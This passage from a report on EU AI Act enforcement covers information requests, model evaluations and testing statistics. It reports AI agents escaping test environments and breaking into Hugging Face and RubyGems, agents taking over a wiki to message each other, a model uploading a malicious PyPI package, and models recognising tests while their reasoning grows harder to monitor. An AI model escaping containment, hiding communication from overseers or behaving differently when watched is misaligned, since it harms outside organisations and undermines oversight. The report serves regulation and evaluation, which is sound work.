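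A person treated unfairly by a product can use the public tool only if the AI Office supervises that product. If the sender consents, the office can pass the complaint to a national authority that protects fundamental rights. A complaint about an unrelated firm's hiring tool should go directly to a national authority, but the complainant can't yet rely on the Act's rules for high-risk systems because they have been postponed.

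The whistleblower tool is the only one of the three with deadlines for a reply. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes these deadlines. The tool has run since November 2025 and is open to both current and former employees, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation. That protection will do little for an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work is done, so engineers there have to rely mainly on the tool's encryption and anonymity.

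### What the Commission learned about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that the intrusion lasted roughly four days and involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Anthropic then disclosed that a model had gained access to three outside organisations during its own tests.

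Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. But on 31 July a Commission official told journalists in Brussels that both companies had informed it privately before their incidents became public. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in. Both accounts may be right, since members of Parliament wouldn't see a private notice to the AI Office. The official didn't say how long before the public the Commission was told, so Benifei could still be right that the EU was too passive, even if it didn't first learn of the break-in from the blog post.

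The other two cases are less favourable to OpenAI. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to leave each other about 18,000 messages. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the wiki to the Austrian city of Graz. Outside researchers found the messages, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known about it for weeks.

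On 11 September, independent researchers described how OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. RubyGems had stopped new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry only for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for weaknesses to exploit. A week later, the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but still had no formal incident report.

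It is uncertain whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed one, and Cornelißen dates the confirmation to 7 September. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki. Both accounts appear to be based on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier may have been confirming the Hugging Face report, and some journalists may have thought he meant the wiki, which was in the news that week. He refused to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay".

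OpenAI had some grounds for thinking that it did not need to report the wiki incident. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company treated the episode as misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. The Code sets a deadline for reporting security breaches but none for reporting misalignment that causes no damage. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI told the public the field had no "clear standard for how to report misalignment". On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases.

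Silence about the RubyGems incident is harder to excuse. RubyGems, an outside service, had to close registrations and clean up, which looks much more like a cybersecurity breach than like odd behaviour on an abandoned website. Uncertainty about what the agents did is a poor reason not to report, because the Code lets a company file an incomplete first report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. This would fit the fact that the one case it clearly reported was the most serious.

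Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agree that the law required a report on Hugging Face, but warn that it may not require one for future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel. When the panel met Virkkunen in October, its experts also warned that many incidents may go unreported. The wiki and RubyGems cases support these concerns, since the public learned the facts of both from researchers with no official role. A duty to report can't reveal incidents that a provider has failed to notice or has classed as minor.

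The timing also limited what the Commission could do, because all these incidents happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duty to report had existed for a year. Regnier has since warned publicly that the Commission could recall models, and the AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent the requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered.

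### Whether the Act reaches unreleased models

Those requests raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, which the incident reports had left open. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that experts doubted it does and that the EU was investigating the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also described an investigation. The formal step so far is a request for information, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

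The case against the Commission rests on the wording of the Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an internal research model is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, so Article 55 does not apply to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. A company facing a fine could also argue that EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis.

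The Commission answers that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Act offers support for this. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model can also begin months before release. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines those tests as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

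In practice the Commission claims less power than its statement about the whole lifecycle implies. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the break-in would count as affecting the EU market. The comparison is more a reason to give a regulator this power than evidence that the Act grants it. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it doesn't by itself bring an unreleased model under the Act.

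The Commission's position is strongest when an incident involves a model already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, and a provider can't easily use the testing exemption to avoid its duties for a product it already sells. OpenAI says the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but if that model shared a large pre-training run with a product sold in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one model under its non-binding guidelines. If the unreleased model came from a new run and OpenAI never meant to sell it, the critics have the stronger argument.

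Companies first test their most capable models internally, often with safeguards removed, and these incidents happened at that stage. If the critics are right, the reporting duty would begin only after the period in which an escape is most likely. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

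Even if the AI Office won in court, it might not have a suitable remedy. Its strongest orders concern a model's availability on the EU market, so they would have little effect on a model that was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested relying on the Code instead. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could spell out what that means for tests. For example, it could expect a company to cut its agents off from the internet until it has fixed the problem.

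## Demanding documents and answers

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model provider to hand over documents and answer questions. This is the first of its formal powers, and by early December 2026 it was the only one the Commission was known to have used on model providers.

### How a request works

The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require providers to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to open formal proceedings first, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines.

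Before requesting information, the AI Office can choose to start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The law doesn't define what this involves, so in practice it may look much like a compliance dialogue. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does a request for information. Restarts can extend the period to ten years at most, not counting time spent in court.

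The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The provider or its EU representative must answer. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from people legally authorized to represent it. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors.

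The law sets no standard number of days for a reply. The procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces in full, require the Commission to weigh the provider's ability to defend itself against the need for an efficient investigation. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then checks whether the reasons are sound and whether a delay could harm the investigation. Providers submit answers electronically with a secure signature. A file that the Commission can't open counts as not received, although the sender gets a chance to fix it.

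Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, so a provider can't refuse a request on the grounds that the answer would reveal how it trains its models. The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, but once it has opened proceedings it can make the provider justify each claim of secrecy, document by document. The provider may also have to supply a version with the secrets blacked out and a short description of each deletion. If it doesn't, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. If the Commission rejects a claim and plans to disclose the information, the provider has a week to object.

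### Why a bad answer is punishable in itself

The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer even if the provider has otherwise complied with the Act. A provider knows far more about its model than the AI Office does, so if the Commission could punish only the underlying breach, a company that had neglected a risk would gain by hiding the evidence. With the separate penalty, the Commission only has to show that the answer was wrong, which it might learn from a whistleblower, a later incident or the company's own Model Report. Cornelißen points out that the maximum fine is the same as for other breaches.

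A company that gives a misleading answer can also lose a favourable outcome, because the Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were headed "Simple request for information" but were not that simple. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have already checked whether their models were covered, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about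 Article 55.

The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. Cornelißen says there were more than 30 recipients in total. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, gives that figure for the copyright questions alone. The safety questions probably went to far fewer companies, since few make models with systemic risk.

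The copyright strand was aimed at developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The safety strand covered three topics:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and the buildings and computers that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. In October, Virkkunen added that the questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin reports.
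- **External evaluation:** how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring of use:** how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

None of the safety questions reported so far concerns discrimination.

The word "simple" may matter legally. Other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, distinguish a simple request from one made by formal decision, and a company risks a fine for not answering only the second kind. Euractiv describes a similar sequence here, in which the Commission would respond to silence with a new request and only then threaten a fine. But Article 91 doesn't make this distinction. It requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a company that ignored a request because it was called "simple" would be taking a risk.

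### When OpenAI and Anthropic received requests

Reports conflict on whether the two companies behind the summer's best-known incidents were among the first recipients. The evidence, in order of date, is as follows:

- **26 August:** Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted them.
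- **1 September:** Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies and linked them to the incidents.
- **13 September:** Cornelißen wrote that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but had not said whether either had received one.
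- **9 October:** dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks.
- **14 October:** Euronews also reported requests to both.
- **6 December:** Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, dated the requests to October. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that both companies had received requests and replied.

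OpenAI and Anthropic probably received no requests in August and got their own around the start of October. That fits Virkkunen's explanation in August, since both companies were already talking to the Commission. However, when Virkkunen described the requests in her October speeches, she listed the same three topics as in August and named no companies, so some reporters may have attached the two names to the August letters. The spokesperson has confirmed the requests, so only their date is uncertain.

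In November, the Commission asked both companies more questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a second formal request or an informal follow-up. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission was not sure it knew of them all.

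By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open them in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models, which is disputed.

### A vague request and a precise one

How much the AI Office learns from a request depends heavily on the wording. In an invented example, recruiters use a company's model to shortlist job applicants, and the office writes:

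> Please describe how you test your model for bias.

The company can truthfully reply that it tests every model extensively before release and has found no significant bias. The office learns almost nothing. It would also struggle to prove that the answer was incomplete, because it never specified what a complete answer would contain. A better request would read:

> For the model version you released on 1 September 2026, please provide the following for every test since 1 January of whether it treats job applicants differently by ethnicity, sex or age:
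>
> 1. the full test set, including the CVs and the instructions to the model;
> 2. the number of CVs in each group and the number of times you ran each one;
> 3. the share of applicants the model shortlisted in each group;
> 4. every run that failed, that you stopped early or that you left out of your final report, with the reason;
> 5. the name and role of the person who accepted the remaining risk, the date, and the documents that person saw.
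>
> If any of these does not exist, please say so.

Suppose the model shortlists 450 of 900 applicants with majority names and 30 of 100 with minority names. The shares are 50% and 30%, but the overall share of 48% doesn't show this gap.

That 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 100 minority applicants its margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the company had tested only ten minority applicants and the model had shortlisted three, the gap would be the same but the margin would be about 29 points, and the result could easily be luck.

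The question about failed and omitted runs is meant to prevent selective reporting. A company that ran five tests and reported only the most favorable one would mislead regulators even if every number was correct. The last question requires the company to say whether anyone with authority looked at the results and decided that the model was safe enough to release.

The request would also need a legal basis, for which the office could cite Article 55. It could state that its purpose is to check how the company assessed discrimination as a possible systemic risk. That purpose would be valid even if the company had dropped discrimination from its list of risks. Limiting the request to one model version, one use and eight months of testing would make it easier to defend as necessary.

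When the AI Office makes precise requests, someone has to read the test sets it receives, and the office has few people who can. Precise requests can also miss problems the office didn't anticipate, so it makes sense to add one open question about any other evidence of unequal treatment.

### What complete documents can leave open

The company in the example could answer every question honestly and still have chosen the standard by which it passed. If it defines "significant" bias as a gap of more than 25 points, it can find a 20-point gap and accurately report no significant bias. It may have tested only CVs in English, or stopped testing as soon as one result met its target. The company would probably present these choices in its documents as details of method, but each involves a judgment about how much unfairness or uncertainty is acceptable.

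Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves too many such judgments to providers. The Code lists the stages at which they must disclose something, but gives them wide discretion over what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification. In one of Lena's examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. In another, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway. It treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better tests could measure that loss more accurately, but they couldn't determine how much loss is too much. Answers to the Commission's November question about monitoring couldn't determine that either if the question covers only facts.

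Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that safety then depends on a company's goodwill and commercial interests happening to favour it.

Martino Lena's remedy is a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life that require a judgment of this kind. It could follow the stages in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would still make their own decisions, but they would record each one and the reasons for it. The office could then compare companies and question the outliers. In the hiring example, one entry would be the gap at which a company considers bias significant,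 and a company that used a threshold of 25 points would stand out if its competitors used five.

Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the taxonomy and thinks a first version could draw on documents that are already public. The AI Office could start before then by turning the taxonomy into standard questions for Article 91 requests, which would also reach companies that haven't signed the Code.

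The taxonomy would work less well if every company chose a similarly lenient standard, because there would be no outliers to question. The AI Office would then need its own view of what is acceptable. The taxonomy also would not show whether a company's account was true. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much compute a company used and what its evaluations found. The most direct way to check evaluation results is to run the tests again on the model.

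## Getting access to a model and testing it

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or through experts the Commission appoints. The provider must grant access, which can include the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

The AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested information under Article 91 and what it received is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting information first. The Act gives a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical trigger for such an investigation but doesn't require one.

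OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions about the 2026 incidents. If the Commission finds the answers insufficient, it can test their models to check compliance. It could also investigate cyber risk or loss of control without waiting for better answers. Whether the Act covers unreleased models is disputed. If it doesn't, the AI Office can test GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

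The AI Office must consult the European AI Board before an evaluation, but the Board has no veto. As with a request for information, the office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, in this case about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This helps the office find out what the provider has already tested and decide what access to ask for.

### What the demand for access contains

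The Commission's decision must state the same basic points as a request for information, plus the reasons for demanding access. Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets the procedural rules for evaluations, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

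It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could technically grant access through a connection too slow to be useful. If one attempt at a task takes two hours, 300 attempts take 25 days when run one after another, but one day when run 25 at a time.

Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks a tester's questions about cyberattacks or a low cap on the number of questions would probably break this rule.

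The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that could record the testers' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions, work out what the regulator suspects, and even train its next model on those questions. But there are good reasons to limit this power, because logs also help a provider detect misuse and dispute results it thinks are wrong. The issue has already come up in talks between Anthropic and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, over access to the Mythos model. Those talks covered how far the company could see into EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

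### What each level of access reveals

The regulation lists several kinds of access and allows the Commission to ask for all the access the provider's own employees have. The table starts with what any customer can see.

| Access | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|
| **Public interface** | How the finished product behaves and how often it refuses. The tester often can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or a safeguard blocked it. |
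| **Internal access** | What the model can do without its outer filters, and how versions that customers never see behave. |
| **Source code** | How the filters, monitoring and test-scoring programs work, including flaws that a sample of questions would miss. |
| **Model weights** | What the model can do after someone retrains it to stop refusing, as a thief could. |
| **Hosting infrastructure** | Which version customers really get, which tools and safeguards surround it, and how well the provider protects it. |
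| **System state** | What happens inside the model as it answers. The tester can change its internal values and see whether its behaviour changes. |

These levels of access don't always include the ones below them. Someone with the source code but not the weights can read how a safeguard works but can't run the model. Employees also have access to more than the model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* page, which calls for experts on evaluators who work inside companies, mentions training data, internal usage logs, monitoring systems and incident records as possible kinds of access.

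The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights for a test that works equally well through an interface. Providers reasonably worry about sharing weights, because each extra copy could be stolen. The regulation doesn't require the provider to hand over a copy, so testers could work with the weights on the provider's computers.

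The Act allows access through interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". That last phrase is broad, so a provider would have a weak objection if it argued that the Act mentions only interfaces and source code and that an implementing regulation can't add to them.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The implementing regulation covers access but doesn't prescribe a method for the tests. The closest thing to a shared method comes from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network, which completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers four topics: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, making results comparable,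 bringing out a model's abilities, and running tests and tracking the results.

Suppose the AI Office evaluates a new model because it worries that the model could help unskilled criminals shut down hospital networks.

**Risk scenario.** The testers first describe how the harm would happen. For example, a criminal with basic computer skills and €1,000 uses the model to break into a hospital's computer systems and lock its patient records. The testers use the scenario to decide whose skills to assume, what budget to allow and which steps the model has to complete. Members of the network disagree about whether every evaluation needs a scenario, since some evaluations only measure performance on a public benchmark. A regulator almost always needs one, because it has to connect the result to a harm that the Act covers.

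Next, the testers set the threshold at which a result would change the AI Office's response, such as a success rate of 1% per attempt. Setting it in advance prevents anyone from choosing a convenient figure after seeing the results. When resources are short, France's evaluation institute similarly recommends first identifying the decision the test will inform, then running a quick test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

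**Task design.** The testers build a simulated hospital network with help from people who run real ones. They also give the task to a weaker model, or to people without a model, because they learn nothing about the new model from a task that anyone can do. They must keep the simulation separate from the real internet, since a model could reach it if the test is misconfigured. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this had happened with four of its models during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry.

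**Elicitation** is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools for running commands and keeping notes, and allow it more time to reason. If they have access to the weights, they can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Testers need the model's best performance when they evaluate what attackers could achieve, but should copy ordinary conditions when they evaluate ordinary use.

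**Runs.** The testers repeat the task many times, with the same settings, and record the model version, instructions, tools and results.

When analysing the results, evaluators read the records of individual attempts as well as the final score. The model might have succeeded because someone left a password in a file, or failed because one of its tools was broken. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists such checks, along with estimates of uncertainty, among the points on which network members agree.

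Members also agree that evaluators' reports should describe each evaluation separately, explain how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. In the hospital case, the reader needs to know whether the model passed the 1% threshold, how certain that is, and what the test left out.

### Four qualities of a sound evaluation

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose four qualities for evaluations that regulators rely on. Their working paper predates the network's guidance, but the four qualities remain a useful checklist:

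- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. In the hospital case, this requires enough attempts, working tools and tasks that the model hasn't seen in training.
- **External validity:** the result holds outside the test. If real hospitals have staff who notice intruders and the simulated one doesn't, the test may overstate the danger.
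- **Reproducibility:** someone with the same data, code and settings gets a consistent result.
- **Portability:** other institutions can run the test on their own computers and on other models without rebuilding it. The AI Office would need this to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

Publishing a test makes it easier to reproduce, but developers may then train on it, deliberately or by accident, which ruins its internal validity. Canada's AI safety institute suggests publishing the purpose and method but holding back dangerous details and sensitive test data. The AI Office could do the same, giving a provider enough information to contest a finding without releasing the whole test.

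Published test results are usually hard to reproduce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In pairs of reports on the same model and test, outside organisations gave 16.6% of these details and developers gave none. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so there was usually no other score to check a developer's against.

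These results were mostly public, and a provider may give the AI Office much more detail in private. Still, the figures are a good reason for the office to ask for test settings as well as scores and to rerun at least some tests itself.

### How many attempts are enough

Rare successes are easy to miss. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n attempts is:

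(1 − p)^n

Suppose the model never breaks into the simulated hospital in 60 attempts. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of no successes would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so 60 failures barely rule out a success rate of 5%. They are easily compatible with a rate of 1%, at which the model would fail all 60 attempts about 55% of the time.

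To show that the model's success rate is below the 1% threshold, the testers need about 300 attempts without a success, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). When there are no successes, they can estimate the highest rate they can't rule out by dividing three by the number of attempts, which gives 5% for 60 attempts and 1% for 300. If the model succeeds once, they need about 475 attempts to show that it is below the threshold.

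A success rate of 1% may sound harmless, but an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

That is 63%, and an attacker with a cheap, automated tool could make 100 attempts in a day. A per-attempt threshold is therefore not very useful unless the risk scenario specifies how many attempts an attacker could afford.

The 63% figure is too high because real attempts are not fully independent. A hospital may notice the first few and block the rest. But 300 failures against one simulated network reveal little about other hospitals, which may have weaknesses that this network lacks. Spreading the attempts over many different networks is usually better, even though each one costs money to build.

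More attempts and more networks also make an evaluation more expensive for the AI Office and the provider. The office's researchers co-wrote a paper in the journal *Science* on how to learn enough about risks without imposing too heavy a burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). In the hospital case, a sensible compromise would be to run 60 attempts first. Several successes would show that the model is over the threshold, and the office would need the full 300 only if there were few or none.

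### How tests can mislead

Even hundreds of attempts can give the wrong answer if something is wrong with the test or the model version. Four problems are especially relevant to a regulator.

**Weak elicitation** makes a model look less capable than it is. Large changes in the score after small changes in instructions or tools are a warning sign. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about 52% of cases. Different scoring rules or versions may explain some of those differences, but a single score from one organisation is still weak evidence of what a model can't do. Testers can keep improving the tools and instructions until the score stops rising, and report how much it rose.

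Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, an older model with downloadable weights, for measuring whether the model complied with harmful requests but ignoring how cheaply users could retrain it to comply. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, avoids underestimating the model's ability but may overestimate it. A tester with access to the weights can remove the refusals and measure the ability directly.

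**Leaked test items** can make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions or their answers were in the training data, the model may reproduce a memorised solution without being able to solve similar problems. For example, if it solves 80% of the published tasks but only 50% of new ones that experts consider equally hard, the gap suggests memorisation. Testers can also check whether the model can complete an item from its first few words and, if the provider grants access, search the training data for the test items. The best protection is to write new tasks and keep them secret, which is another reason for the power to switch off logging.

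Testers may test a different version of the model from the one customers use. Providers update models often and surround them with filters, tools and hidden instructions, so a result for one configuration may not hold for another. Testers can check the exact version on the provider's servers, then repeat a sample of tasks through the public interface. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, the testers have probably tested the wrong configuration.

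**Models that recognise tests** may behave better during an evaluation than in normal use. Testers can check for this by comparing a model's behaviour on an obviously artificial version of a task and on one that is as realistic as possible. They can also look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This makes access to the system state more valuable, because testers can look for signs of recognition inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. These methods are imperfect, so dangerous behaviour in a test is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than good behaviour is that it is safe.

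### What the AI Office has tested

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. The policy groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarises want evaluations to be the next step after the information requests.

The AI Office has some practical experience with testing. In July 2025 it took part in the network's third joint testing exercise among governments and was one of three members that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise did not involve investigating a provider, so it gave the office no practice in demanding access from an unwilling company.

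The AI Office was slow to fill the posts that matter most for testing. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until it appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). It still had no lead scientific adviser then. According to the job advertisement, reported by Euronews (2025), the adviser's duties include leading the scientific approach to general-purpose AI, with a particular focus on testing and evaluation. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now holds the post (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He researches how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, which is close to the problem of judging a model from a limited number of attempts.

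### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

ENISA has tested some of the most capable models, but under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and had also received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had previously received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

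OpenAI gave ENISA access to its model much faster than Anthropic did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. Anthropic presented the first Mythos model in April. It began negotiating with ENISA in late May, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Part of the delay was outside Anthropic's control, because a US government order barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and the company had to switch the model off worldwide until the restriction ended on 30 June. But ENISA still had to wait another two months for access after that.

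ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, so outsiders can't tell how far ENISA's results would apply to the version that other organisations use.

It is unclear how much the AI Act contributed to this access. In the spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, IAPP reported. Anthropic gave ENISA access about five weeks after those powers began. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, but so may a letter from 30 members of the European Parliament in May, and the Commission hasn't said what led to the access.

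The Commission didn't use Article 92 for ENISA's testing, and ENISA doesn't enforce the rules on models, so The Next Web goes too far in describing the testing as one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create. Permission to use a model defensively may not cover a full test of how well it can be used for attacks, which a systemic-risk evaluation would need. Under Article 92, the Commission could specify the components it wanted, set a deadline and reject constraints that hindered the evaluation.

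The EU is also building more capacity for such tests. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are preparing a secure platform with simulated environments, due by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces an EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office. The Commission expects this capacity to be operational in 2027.

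## Testing a model for discrimination and other harms to rights

Testers can rarely detect discrimination from a single answer, whereas a simulated break-in into a network either succeeds or fails. There may be good reasons to reject one job applicant, so testers have to compare how a model treats many similar people. The harm also depends on what an employer, bank or public agency does with the model's answer. A sociotechnical evaluation therefore assesses a model together with the people and institutions that use it.

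### Why one test can't settle the question

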